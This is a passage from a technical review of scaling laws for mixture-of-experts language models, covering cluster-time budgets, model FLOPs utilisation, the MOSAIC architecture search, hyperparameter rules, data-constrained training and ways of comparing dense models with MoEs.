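DeepSeek also emphasises deployment. At a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of its predecessor's FLOPs per generated token, and V4-Flash needs 10%. The same concern plausibly kept the active parameter counts low, though this is an inference.

The amount of text a developer has collected may also influence how many tokens it trains on. V4-Pro has nearly four times the active parameters of V4-Flash but trained on almost the same amount of text, and Trinity Mini and Nano trained on the same 10 trillion tokens. Under a compute-optimal rule, the larger model would get more text. Each company seems to have assembled one large collection and trained each of its models on nearly all of it, though none gives this as the reason for its token counts.

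With Kimi K2's budget and a cap of 1.04 trillion total parameters, the joint law gives an optimum of 8 to 16 experts per layer, 90 billion to 180 billion active parameters and 16 to 60 training tokens per active parameter. K2 has far fewer active parameters and about 480 tokens for each, so the memory cap alone does not explain its design. Lifetime use could explain it. With the constants for 32 experts, K2's split between active parameters and tokens satisfies the condition for lifetime use if Moonshot expected the model to process about six tokens for every training token, or some 90 trillion in total. Both estimates extrapolate the law nearly 6,000-fold beyond its largest run, so they show only that heavy use is a plausible explanation.

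Moonshot has since moved the other way with Kimi K3, which has more than three times K2's active parameters. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter analysis, Moonshot argues that open-model developers have focused too much on compute after deployment and too little on larger pretraining runs, and contrasts its approach with DeepSeek-V4's focus on cheap long-context use.

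## When the budget is cluster time instead of FLOPs

SK Telecom's budget for A.X K1 relied on an expected speed per chip. Unlike the number of chips and days, that speed depends on the model, because the same chips do more useful arithmetic per second on some architectures than on others. A FLOPs budget doesn't account for this. It gives every candidate model the same number of FLOPs, however long the cluster would take to perform them. Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon estimated the speed of many MoEs on one cluster. The models with the narrowest experts typically ran at about 8% of the chips' peak speed, and some with wider experts reached 20%.

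### From GPU-hours to useful FLOPs

Developers train on GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic, and pay for them by the hour. A rented cluster has a fixed ceiling on what it can compute:

peak FLOPs = number of GPUs × peak speed per GPU × seconds of training

Nvidia's B200 GPU has a peak speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second in the 16-bit number format that Sarkar and colleagues used. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is the share of the peak that becomes computation the model needs:

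MFU = (6 × N_act × tokens per step) / (seconds per step × number of GPUs × peak speed per GPU)

A step is one update of the parameters. Suppose a model with 14.5 billion active parameters trains on 256 B200s, with 2.1 million tokens in each step. One step needs 6 × 14.5 billion × 2.1 million = 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, which the cluster could do in 0.32 seconds at peak speed. If the step takes 2.6 seconds, the MFU is 12%.

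Extra work doesn't count towards the MFU, even when it keeps the GPUs busy. For example, developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results in the forward pass and recomputing them in the backward pass, which lengthens each step and lowers the MFU.

A cluster also spends some of its rented time saving checkpoints, restarting after failures and waiting for data. Goodput is the share of the time that remains for training, and it gives the number of FLOPs the developer really gets:

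deliverable FLOPs = peak FLOPs × MFU × goodput

Published training times rarely separate these factors. For example, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 4,977 GPU-hours for one stage of training. That figure includes startup and recovery, but the paper's accounting omits discarded runs and retries.

### Why MoEs use less of the peak

A large MoE does not fit in one GPU's memory, so developers spread its experts over several. The router may pick experts on any of these GPUs, so in every MoE layer the GPUs send tokens to one another and then return the results. The amount of data grows with the number of experts each token uses, and the time needed to send it depends on how the GPUs are connected. In the servers that DeepSeek used for its V3 model, eight GPUs share links about four times as fast as those between servers, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025).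 DeepSeek spread the model's 256 experts over eight servers, and each token uses eight experts, so a single token might travel to all eight servers. DeepSeek changed the router so that no token uses more than four servers. This halves the worst-case traffic on the slow links but narrows the choice of experts.

Without such measures, this exchange can take up to 60% of training time in models like DeepSeek-V3, according to Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *MegaScale-MoE* that communication of all kinds took 32% of training time in one of ByteDance's models.

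GPUs also come close to their peak speed only on large matrix products, and experts produce small ones. If each token goes to 2 of 96 experts, the average expert gets one token in 48. Sarkar and colleagues found that treating the experts' work as one large product can overstate the GPU's efficiency by up to ten times. The many small operations also need more instructions from the CPU, and the GPU sits idle when the CPU can't issue them fast enough. In Nvidia's measurements, matrix products took about 70% of the running time in Llama 3 405B, a dense model, and under 50% in DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model.

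Developers also split large models by depth. Each group of GPUs holds a run of consecutive blocks, called a stage, and each step's tokens pass through the stages in small portions. The last stage is idle until the first portion reaches it, and the first stage is idle while the last portion passes through the others. With 8 stages and 8 portions, each stage works for 8 of 15 turns. With 32 portions, it works for 32 of 39. Jin and colleagues trained a 352-billion-parameter MoE with a fixed number of tokens per step, and its MFU fell from 32.5% on 240 GPUs to 27.9% on 1,440, because more GPUs left fewer portions for each pipeline.

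### A scaling law with sparsity and granularity

Sarkar and colleagues' method, MOSAIC, combines a scaling law for the loss with an estimate of cluster speed. The law comes from about 150 training runs with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters, up to 79 billion total parameters, sparsity from 0.50 to 0.98 and 3 billion to 56 billion tokens. With their constants it is:

L = 0.3129 + 8.462/N_tot^0.1048 + 88.32/D^0.2070 + 0.1828/(1 − S)^0.1249 + 0.7123/((1 − S)^0.5567 × N_tot^0.1702 × G^0.9513)

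This law has the same form as Abnar and colleagues' law, with granularity added, but its sparsity term rises as more parameters are inactive, whereas theirs falls. Under this law, a sparser model is therefore always worse at a fixed total size and token count. Sparsity helps only by allowing more tokens or more total parameters within the same budget. On the largest tenth of the runs, which Sarkar and colleagues left out of the fit, the typical error was 0.008 nats. The data determine only two of the eleven constants separately, although the predicted losses are more stable than the constants.

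Granularity appears only in the last term, which shrinks by nearly three quarters when G rises from 1 to 4. Beyond that, the predicted loss keeps falling as experts get narrower, but the measured losses levelled off or rose slightly at G = 8. The formula therefore probably underestimates the loss for the narrowest experts.

When only FLOPs are limited, the law predicts the lowest loss at the highest sparsity tested, which matches the experiments of Abnar and colleagues. Sarkar and colleagues solved the law at five budgets between 3 × 10¹⁹ and 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. At each budget, loss fell as sparsity rose, with more total parameters and fewer active ones. The predicted loss must eventually rise, because the formula's last two terms grow without limit as S approaches 1. At 10²¹ FLOPs and G = 4, the published constants put the minimum near S = 0.995, but the sparsest run had a sparsity of 0.981,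 so the data cannot confirm it.

Following this advice makes training take longer. Sarkar and colleagues estimated that, on 512 GPUs with a budget of 10²² FLOPs, the sparsest models need 1.70 times as long per useful FLOP as the least sparse ones, and models with the narrowest experts need 2.66 times as long as those with the widest. In both comparisons, the model with the lowest loss for its FLOPs was also the slowest.

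A small cluster may not be able to finish the planned training run in time. Over five days, 32 B200s can perform at most 3.1 × 10²² FLOPs, so a plan for 3.3 × 10²¹ useful FLOPs needs an MFU of 10.6%. Sarkar and colleagues estimate that models with sparsity above 0.96 cannot reach it. When they budgeted cluster time instead of FLOPs, the best sparsity moved from the sparse edge of the tested range to its interior, where the predicted loss was 0.031 nats lower than at the edge.

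### Estimating a model's speed before training it

To compare candidates this way, a developer needs the MFU of models that nobody has trained. Sarkar and colleagues timed the basic operations on the GPUs they planned to use: matrix products of many shapes, the experts' grouped products, attention, routing, and transfers of different sizes within and between servers. The measured transfer speeds differed from what the hardware specifications imply by up to eight times. For any model and any way of dividing it among the GPUs, their estimator looks up these timings and adds up the time for one step:

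- the computation in the blocks, or the time the processor takes to issue the instructions, whichever is longer
- the waiting at the start and end of the pipeline
- the extra work on the first and last stages, which hold the embedding and unembedding tables
- any transfers that cannot overlap with computation
- the update of the parameters

One correction, fitted to real runs, adjusts the total for delays between servers and for overlap within them.

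They tested the estimates on models with 0.7 billion, 5.4 billion and 18 billion active parameters, using 32 to 512 GPUs. The average error in MFU was 9.6%, 9.0% and 13.2% respectively. For the two larger models, the five layouts with the highest estimates were also the five fastest in practice. For the smallest model, four of the five layouts with the highest estimates were among the five fastest.

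For the 18-billion-parameter model, the fastest layout had 3.1 times the MFU of the slowest. Most of the difference came from whether the layout followed two rules: token exchange between experts should stay inside one eight-GPU server, and each step should be split into at least four microbatches per pipeline stage.

### Searching over models and layouts together

MOSAIC then goes through the possible models one by one:

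1. It builds a model from four choices: a size, which sets the depth and width together, the number of experts E, the number of active experts K, and the granularity G. The main search allowed up to 1,560 combinations and dropped those with a sparsity below 0.7.
2. It lists the ways of dividing that model among the GPUs, discards any that need more than 179 gigabytes per GPU, and keeps the one with the highest estimated MFU.
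3. It divides the deliverable FLOPs by 6 × N_act to find how many tokens the model can train on, up to a cap of 150 per active parameter.
4. It puts the total parameters, sparsity, tokens and granularity into the scaling law and records the loss.

The layout affects the loss only through the number of tokens, so we can choose the fastest layout for each model before considering the loss.

In the main case, a developer has 256 B200s for 20 days. The calculation for the winning model runs as follows:

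- The peak is 256 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 1,728,000 seconds = 9.95 × 10²³ FLOPs.
- The model has 48 blocks and 96 experts per layer, of which 2 run on each token alongside one shared expert. Its granularity is 4.
- It has 14.5 billion active parameters and a sparsity of 0.956, so N_tot = 14.5 billion/0.044, or about 330 billion.
- The estimated MFU is 12.4%. With goodput set to 1, the cluster delivers 1.23 × 10²³ FLOPs.
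- That is enough for 98 tokens per active parameter, or 1.42 trillion tokens.
- The predicted loss is 0.313 + 0.525 + 0.270 + 0.270 + 0.012 = 1.390.

Another candidate, with 32 experts per layer and G = 2, has an MFU of about 19.5% and delivers 1.94 × 10²³ FLOPs, 58% more than the winner, but its predicted loss is still higher. Under the law, training the winning model on 58% more tokens would lower its data term by only 0.024 nats, and going from G = 4 to G = 2 would cancel 0.011 of that reduction. The rest of the candidate's disadvantage must come from fewer total parameters or more FLOPs per token.

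The same arithmetic gives the break-even MFU for wider or narrower experts. With total and active parameters fixed, doubling expert width would improve the winning model only if it raised MFU from 12.4% to more than 15.2%. Halving the width would help only if MFU stayed above 11.2%. Arcee had limited time and compute for Trinity Large, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* gives throughput as the reason for choosing wider experts.

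The winning design is less certain than the calculation suggests. Its budget is about 150 times that of the largest run used to fit the law, and it trains on 98 tokens per active parameter, while those runs used at most 70. Several of the margins above are close to the law's typical error of 0.008 nats, which Sarkar and colleagues measured on much smaller models.

Part of the low MFU also comes from the batch size, which they fixed at 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens throughout the search. The winning layout has 8 pipeline stages and 32 copies of the pipeline, so each copy gets 32 sequences per step and processes them in 8 microbatches of 4. That is one microbatch per stage, but their own rule is four. Memory limits may have required such a deep pipeline, since a shallower one would put more of the 330 billion parameters on each GPU. A larger batch would raise the MFU, though it could change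 how much the model learns from each token.

### How the best design changes with the cluster

Sarkar and colleagues repeated the search for runs of 10 to 40 days on 256 GPUs, and for 30-day runs on 128 to 1,024 GPUs. These budgets range from 5 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁴ peak FLOPs. The best sparsity stayed between 0.915 and 0.963, with no steady trend. Sparser models run more slowly or take up too much memory, and the reduction in loss from the extra sparsity does not make up for it.

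The best granularity was 4 at most budgets, 8 for the longest run and 2 for the largest cluster, though the nearest alternatives were often almost as good. The best model's active size stayed at 14 to 15 billion parameters regardless of run length, but rose to 34 billion on 512 GPUs and 58 billion on 1,024. A longer run allows more training tokens but doesn't change the model's speed or the available memory. Extra GPUs also add memory, which may be why the best model grew with the cluster and hardly at all with time.

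Kimi K3's sparsity of 0.963 is at the top of this range, and Kimi K2's 0.969 is just above it. Moonshot trained both on far larger budgets and different hardware, so they support the range only loosely.

### Four real runs

To test the method, Sarkar and colleagues searched for models to train on 64 GPUs for 10 days. They picked four from the ranked results, all with two routed experts per token, and trained each on more than 200 billion tokens. The last column gives the measured MFU as a fraction of the fastest run's, because Sarkar and colleagues did not publish absolute values.

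| Run, by predicted loss | Experts per layer | G | Active parameters | Total parameters | Sparsity | Predicted MFU | Measured MFU, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 4 | 8.5 billion | 250 billion | 0.966 | 14.0% | 0.84 |
| 2 | 128 | 8 | 5.6 billion | 126 billion | 0.956 | 11.6% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 32 | 4 | 8.5 billion | 66 billion | 0.872 | 21.8% | 0.91 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 7.3 billion | 66 billion | 0.889 | 23.3% | 1.00 |

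The measured speeds were in the predicted order. Runs 3 and 4 have almost the same total size and similar sparsity, so they mainly compare wide experts with narrower ones. Run 3, with the narrower experts, had lower loss at equal useful FLOPs and at equal hardware time, even though it ran about 9% slower.

Of the two leading runs, run 2 had the lower loss for most of training when compared at the same number of useful FLOPs. Run 1 got about 1.2 times as many useful FLOPs from the same hardware, and when Sarkar and colleagues plotted loss against hardware time, run 1 took the lead much earlier. They present this as evidence that the ranking depends on what the developer is charged for.

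The margin is thin. The two curves also converge when plotted against useful FLOPs, and at about 10²² FLOPs run 1 moves slightly ahead there too, by no more than the width of the smoothed lines. Both measures therefore narrowly favour the same model by the end of training. The experiment shows that counting hardware time instead of useful FLOPs can change which model leads partway through a run, but it does not show a clear difference in the final choice. Sarkar and colleagues call the results an early validation.

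The search's estimator ranked the runs correctly by MFU but greatly exaggerated the penalty for the sparse models. Relative to run 4, it predicted an MFU of 0.60 for run 1 and 0.50 for run 2, while the measured values were 0.84 and 0.69. If it also exaggerates the penalty elsewhere in the search, the best sparsity on a real cluster is probably higher than the search result.

### Software, hardware and other limits

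Sarkar and colleagues used a fairly basic version of Nvidia's training software and left off many of its newer optimisations, including the fast token exchange that DeepSeek published and the option to divide attention among the GPUs differently from the experts. The winning model's 12.4% MFU is about 280 trillion useful FLOPs per second on each GPU. Nvidia reached 857 trillion per GPU with DeepSeek-V3 in the same 16-bit format, using its optimisations. The comparison is loose because the models differ, Nvidia forced the routing to be perfectly even, and it used GB200 systems, in which 72 GPUs share fast links.

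Software alone can make as much difference as the architecture. On the same 1,440 GPUs, Jin and colleagues cut the time to train their MoE on a trillion tokens from 15.5 days with an earlier version of Nvidia's software to 8.2 days with their own. That 1.88-fold speedup exceeds the 1.70-fold penalty that Sarkar and colleagues estimated for the sparsest models. Under their law, doubling the MFU of the winning model would lower its loss by 0.036 nats.

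Better software would change which model is best mainly if it sped up some models more than others. Making every candidate twice as fast would have the same effect as renting the cluster for twice as long, and the best sparsity hardly changed with the length of the run. The optimisations from Nvidia and ByteDance mostly target the token exchange and the small matrix products, where sparse models with narrow experts lose most of their time, so they would help those models most and move the optimum towards them. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that their basic software may explain why they found no clear trend in granularity.

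The hardware has a similar effect. On eight-GPU H100 servers, DeepSeek-V3's experts are spread over eight servers, and Nvidia estimates that exchanging tokens between them with the standard method would take nearly half of each step. In a GB200 system, the same group of 64 GPUs stays on the fast links, and the processor that issues instructions becomes the main source of delay. Sarkar and colleagues tested only servers with eight B200s, and say that a developer with other hardware has to solve the problem again instead of rescaling their answer.

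They also tied depth to width in every model, so the search could not find a shallower, wider network that might have suited the cluster better. Their assumption of perfect goodput matters less, because failures shorten every candidate's run by about the same proportion unless some architectures fail more often than others.

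## The assumptions behind the allocation rules

Sarkar and colleagues could measure the speed of their own cluster, but their loss formula came from runs far smaller than the one they were planning. Every allocation rule depends on a formula like this, and the conditions of the experiments behind it may not hold for a developer who follows the rule.

### Whether every run was well tuned

A scaling law treats the loss of each run as the best its model could do on its tokens. If one kind of model trained with badly chosen settings, the law records that as a weakness of the architecture. Ludziejewski and colleagues guarded against this by setting the peak learning rate of every run with a formula:

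LR = exp(8.39 − 0.81 × ln N − 0.25 × ln E)

N is the number of active parameters outside the embedding tables. The width-1,024 model from the opening section has 218 million of them, so its rate is 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ as a dense model and 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ with 32 experts. The rule was fitted to models with 1 and 8 experts, then checked on models with 4 and 32. In both checks, the predicted rate was the best or did nearly as well. Without the expert term, the rule looked acceptable at 1 and 8 experts but was clearly off at 32. A law built on that simpler rule would have understated the benefit of experts where the joint law finds it largest.

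Ant Group's researchers went to much sparser models in *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity*. They trained 1,800 models with up to 6 billion total parameters, varying learning rate and batch size together, and fitted:

LR = 0.834 × C^−0.1385 × A^0.1361

batch size = 6.48 × D^0.5181 × A^−0.0841

A = K/E is the share of experts that run on each token. Going from a dense model to one that runs 1 expert in 64 lowers the best learning rate by 43% and raises the best batch size by 42%. The proposed reason is that each expert sees only its share of the batch, so its updates are based on fewer tokens and are noisier. A larger batch reduces the noise, but a 42% increase is far too small to offset a 64-fold drop in tokens per expert, so the learning rate has to fall as well.

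The evidence for including A is stronger for the learning rate than for the batch size. When the Ant Group team left out one sparsity level at a time and predicted it from the others, their typical error in the learning rate was 11%, compared with 28% for a rule without A. For the batch size, including A reduced the error only from 21% to 17%. The team then fixed their predictions for a larger, sparser model before looking at its losses. This model had 12 billion total parameters, used 1 in 64 experts and trained on 159 billion tokens. Two older rules with their published constants gave losses 0.7% and 0.9% higher than the team's rule did. After refitting on the new data, both came within 0.14% of the team's loss.

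At the joint law's 32-expert optimum for 10²¹ FLOPs, a 0.9% higher loss is equivalent to needing about a quarter more compute, roughly what doubling the number of experts saves. Careless transfer of settings can therefore hide the gain from one such doubling when architectures are compared.

Sarkar and colleagues set the learning rate from compute alone, as 3.30 × C^−0.199, because their pilot runs showed no remaining effect of sparsity. Under the Ant Group law, the best rate falls by a quarter between layers that run 1 expert in 8 and those that run 1 in 64. If that holds for their setup too, the learning rate was somewhat too high for their sparsest models, and their own law slightly underestimates the benefit of sparsity. The batch size may matter more. For the winning model in their cluster search, the Ant Group law gives a batch of about 18 million tokens, eight times the one they fixed.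 The factor of eight is only a rough indication, because the Ant Group law comes from shorter runs with a different optimiser, Muon.

The learning-rate rules also agree better on small runs than on large ones. For the width-1,024 model with 32 experts and 16 billion tokens, Ludziejewski and colleagues' rule gives 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ and Sarkar and colleagues' rule gives 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. For the joint law's 32-expert optimum at 10²² FLOPs, they give 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ respectively, a tenfold difference. A developer who takes a model size from one of these laws should test its learning rate before using it.

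Some researchers try to avoid the problem by scaling each layer's initial weights and learning rate so that the best settings stay the same as the model grows. Jiang and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to MoEs in *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers*. The Ant Group team notes that Jiang and colleagues tested it over a narrow range of sparsity.

### Whether the constants are known

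The fitted laws give widely different values for quantities that sound like universal constants. The table lists the loss each law predicts for unlimited model size and tokens, and the exponents of its size and data terms.

| Law | Loss floor | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | 0.47 | 0.115 | 0.147 |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 0.50 dense, 0.61 at S = 0.98 | 0.105 | 0.207 |
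| Abnar and colleagues | 1.40 dense, 1.18 at S = 0.98 | 0.596 | 0.395 |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues, 32 experts | 1.36 | 0.156 | 0.265 |

Different text accounts for some of this, but the laws with lower floors also have smaller exponents. Over a limited range, a term that falls slowly towards a low floor looks almost the same as one that falls faster towards a higher floor.

Replacing Sarkar and colleagues' size term, 8.462/N_tot^0.1048, with 10.31/N_tot^0.12 + 0.104 changes the predicted loss by less than 0.004 nats anywhere between 0.22 billion and 79 billion total parameters, the range of their runs. That is at most half the law's typical error, so the data are barely enough to choose between the two versions. But the second raises the loss floor by a tenth of a nat, and at the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 the two predictions are 0.015 nats apart. The floor drops out when a developer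 solves for the best size, but it still affects the answer because the fitted exponents depend on it.

Sarkar and colleagues restarted their fit 400 times from new starting points and found a long, nearly flat ridge of solutions that fit about equally well. Only the data exponent and the granularity exponent kept their values along this ridge, so the data single out a value for just two of the eleven constants. Tokens and granularity each appear in only one place in the formula, so no other constant can compensate for a change in their exponents. The narrow intervals published for the other nine constants come from refits that all started at the same solution, and Sarkar and colleagues say that these intervals understate the real spread. Their search over architectures did not account for this uncertainty, so they give no margin of error for the winning model.

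*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that scaling exponents are not necessarily universal and that the power-law form itself may be an artefact of overly constrained fits.

### Two laws with opposite signs

Abnar et al. and Sarkar et al. fitted the same sparsity term, c/(1 − S)^λ, but Abnar et al. estimated λ at −0.167 and Sarkar et al. at +0.125. The term therefore shrinks as models get sparser in the first fit and grows in the second.

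One group defines S by counting experts and the other by counting parameters. Adding idle experts raises both measures, so the difference in definition cannot turn a falling term into a rising one or explain the conflict.

The two laws still agree on the overall effect. Suppose a model with 10 billion total parameters runs one full-width expert per token, and the share of idle experts rises from 90% to 98% while total size and tokens stay the same. Under the law of Abnar and colleagues, the sparsity term falls by 0.07 nats and the interaction between sparsity and size adds 0.19, a net rise of 0.11. Under the law of Sarkar and colleagues, with S converted, the two terms add 0.05 and 0.06, also a rise of 0.11.

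Both terms depend on 1 − S, so in a fit one term can shrink and the other grow while the total barely changes. Abnar and colleagues made the terms harder to separate by fitting only compute-optimal models, in which greater sparsity always came with more total parameters and more tokens.

The disagreement matters when a developer extrapolates to larger models. The interaction term shrinks as models grow but the sparsity term does not, so for a large enough model the sign of λ determines whether more sparsity lowers the loss. Under the law of Abnar and colleagues, above about 3.4 trillion total parameters, going from 90% to 98% idle experts lowers the loss with total size and tokens held fixed. The model would improve by doing much less computation on each token, which is hard to believe, and the other law never predicts this. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is close to the size at which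 the two laws' predictions start to conflict.

Sarkar and colleagues estimate that pinning down the sparsity constants would take runs with S near 0.999.

### How far the laws reach beyond their data

The next table compares the runs used to fit four laws with two recent large models. The last column gives the ratio of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's budget, 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, to the largest budget used to fit each law.

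| Law or model | Largest total parameters | Largest budget (FLOPs) | Tokens per active parameter | V4-Pro's budget relative to this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | 3.7 billion | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 330 and above | 490,000 times |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 5.0 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.4 to 73 | 18,000 times |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 79 billion | 8.1 × 10²⁰ | 11 to 70 | 12,000 times |
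| Abnar and colleagues | 30 billion | 10²¹ | – | 9,700 times |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 480 | 3 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 670 | 1 |

Small errors in an exponent become large when extrapolated this far. In the joint law with 32 experts, the loss above the floor falls as C^−0.098 at the best split. If the true exponent differs by 0.005, the predicted loss above the floor is off by 5% after an 18,000-fold increase in budget, equivalent to a 1.6-fold error in compute. The exponents for dense models and 32-expert models differ by only 0.004, which is too little to establish whether the savings from experts keep growing up to the largest budgets.

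Released models also far exceed the tested range of training tokens per active parameter. V4-Pro's ratio is nine times the highest used to fit the joint law. Krajewski and colleagues did test such ratios, but only on models with fewer than 100 million active parameters.

Tests beyond the fitted range are limited. Sarkar and colleagues trained four models to check their cluster search, at 15 to 20 times the largest budget used to fit their law. These runs tested whether the law ranks architectures correctly, which is easier than predicting the loss itself.

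### When fresh text runs out

At 10²² FLOPs, the joint law prescribes 137 billion tokens for a model with 32 experts and 89 billion for a dense model, and it assumes that every token is new. Ludziejewski and colleagues note that the supply of text varies by organisation and field, and many developers in specialised fields or smaller languages have far less than this.

Suppose a developer with a budget of 10²² FLOPs has only 50 billion tokens and trains on them once. Using the whole budget then requires a model with 33 billion active parameters. According to the joint law, the token shortage raises the loss of the 32-expert model by 0.015 nats and that of the dense model by 0.005, equivalent to wasting about 20% and 6% of their compute. The MoE keeps most of its advantage, with a loss of 2.085 nats against 2.162 for the dense model, but it needs about 740 billion total parameters, nearly three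 times as many as without the shortage.

The alternative is to train on the same text several times. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) modelled repeated text as worth less with each pass, so that its total value approaches a ceiling. In their formula for the value of repeated text, extra passes can become useless but never harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that they do become harmful, because a model eventually starts to memorise its training text and gets worse on anything new. They trained hundreds of dense models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, for up to 16 passes. The simplest version of their law adds one penalty to the Chinchilla formula:

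L = c + a/N^α + b/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of extra passes and P is a fitted constant. Repeated tokens still lower the data term, but each extra pass adds a penalty that is larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. In the most detailed version, which has four fitted constants, each pass adds a larger penalty than the one before.

Under that version, the developer should instead make fewer passes above a certain budget and use the compute for a larger model. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training the configuration that each law recommends. The table below gives each configuration's parameters, passes and loss in nats, converted from the paper's reported perplexities.

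| Distinct tokens | Budget (FLOPs) | Chinchilla law, repeats counted as new | Muennighoff and colleagues | Lovelace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 280 million, 12 passes: 3.23 | 500 million, 7 passes: 3.17 | 700 million, 5 passes: 3.13 |
| 500 million | 10¹⁹ | 390 million, 8 passes: 2.94 | 550 million, 6 passes: 2.93 | 700 million, 5 passes: 2.92 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 700 million, 10 passes: 3.02 | 950 million, 7 passes: 2.96 | 2.2 billion, 3 passes: 2.88 |

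The last two rows use the same text, but the budget doubles. A developer who followed either older law would have used twice the compute to train a worse model. These models had fewer than two distinct tokens per parameter. Most large developers face a much less severe shortage, so the size of the effect will not carry over directly.

Lovelace and colleagues trained no MoEs, and it is unclear whether the penalty in their law should use active or total parameters. If the joint law's two optima at 10²² FLOPs had to draw on the same 50 billion tokens, the dense model would need 1.8 passes and the 32-expert model 2.7. In the simplest formula, the MoE's penalty is about 1.5 times the dense model's if active parameters are used, but more than 30 times if total parameters are used, of which the MoE has about 266 billion. Idle experts hold parameters that could memorise text, which favours the total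 count, but each expert sees only a small share of the tokens on any pass, which favours the active count. Until an experiment settles this, a developer who is short of text has more reason to trust the single-pass calculation.

### When the data or the recipe changes

A scaling law describes one dataset and one training method. Abnar and colleagues cite work by DeepSeek (2024) that found models learn more efficiently from better data, so a larger share of the compute should go into model size. This may be one reason the joint law, which was fitted on heavily filtered text, recommends fewer tokens per parameter for dense models than Chinchilla does.

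*Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2025), which Sarkar and colleagues cite, shows that architecture and training settings also change the allocation calculated from a fitted law. The best allocation is sensitive to these choices because the ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the ratio of the coefficients of the model and data terms, raised to the power 2/(α + β). With Chinchilla's corrected constants that power is 2.8, so a recipe that changes the ratio of the two coefficients by 10% changes the best number of tokens per parameter by about 30%. In the joint law with 32 experts, α and β are smaller, so the power is 4.8 and the same 10% changes the best number by about 57%.

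But because the curve is flat, a developer who kept the old split in the 32-expert case would waste only about 1% of the budget. A published number of tokens per active parameter is therefore a reasonable starting point, though not one to copy exactly.

A change in the training recipe does more harm to an allocation rule when it affects one option much more than another. Weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update, is an example. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it to ten times its usual strength cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%, so a developer can make more passes over scarce text before a larger model becomes the better use of the compute.

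## How dense and mixture-of-experts models have been compared

Whether an MoE beats a dense model can depend on whether the two are matched on active FLOPs or on total parameters. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a small MoE overtook a dense model with the same active FLOPs after about 10,000 training steps. It clearly lost to a dense model with the same total parameter count (84.7 million), which did 93 times as much feed-forward computation per token as the MoE.

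The joint law of Ludziejewski and colleagues shows roughly how much the choice of dense model matters. The table compares their best 32-expert model for 10²¹ FLOPs with a different dense model in each row. The 32-expert model has 2.85 billion active and 59 billion total parameters, trains on 58.4 billion tokens and has a predicted loss of 2.249.

| What the dense model matches | Parameters | Tokens | FLOPs | Dense loss | MoE's lead |
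|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters and tokens | 2.85 billion | 58.4 billion | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 2.359 | 0.110 |
| FLOPs, with the best dense split | 5.7 billion | 29.3 billion | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 2.350 | 0.101 |
| Total parameters and FLOPs | 59 billion | 2.8 billion | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 2.449 | 0.200 |
| Total parameters and tokens | 59 billion | 58.4 billion | 2.1 × 10²² | 2.113 | −0.136 |
| GPU-hours, if the MoE's MFU is half the dense model's | 8.2 billion | 41 billion | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 2.287 | 0.038 |

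The comparison in the third row is the most biased toward the MoE, because nobody would train a 59-billion-parameter dense model on 2.8 billion tokens. The dense model does better in the fourth row, but it uses 21 times the compute. The MoE's lead in the last row depends on an assumed gap in MFU, and it would disappear if the MoE's MFU fell below about a third of the dense model's.

Published studies have used nearly all of these bases. Clark and colleagues matched active parameters and tokens. Krajewski and colleagues, and later Ludziejewski and colleagues, matched FLOPs and gave each architecture its best split. In their 1.1-billion-parameter test, Ludziejewski and colleagues also matched total parameters. *Revisiting MoE and Dense Speed-Accuracy Comparisons for LLM Training* (Du, Gunter and colleagues, 2024) matched the time the hardware takes. Sarkar and colleagues also budgeted GPU time,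 but compared MoEs only with one another. Li, Lo and colleagues matched total parameters, FLOPs and the amount of distinct text at once. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) trained every model on the same text and compared MoEs with equal active parameters.

### Efficiency leverage

A difference in nats is hard to compare across datasets, so several groups convert it into compute. Tian and colleagues call the result efficiency leverage:

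leverage = C_dense / C_MoE, where both models reach the same loss

C_dense is the training budget the best dense model needs to reach that loss, and C_MoE is the budget needed by the best model of a given MoE design. A leverage of 2 means the MoE needs half the compute.

Tian and colleagues trained over 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters and fitted a formula for leverage with three inputs: the activation ratio A, the granularity G and the budget C. With their constants it is:

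leverage = Â^(α − 0.117 × log₂ G + 0.0167 × (log₂ G)²)

Â = A + 0.0163

α = 1.23 − 0.0761 × log₁₀ C

The paper prints every logarithm without a base. These bases reproduce its predictions. C is the budget by Tian and colleagues' own count, about a third of 6 × N_act × D. For a budget of 10²² FLOPs, one expert in 32 active and a granularity of 12, the steps are:

1. Â = 0.0313 + 0.0163 = 0.0476.
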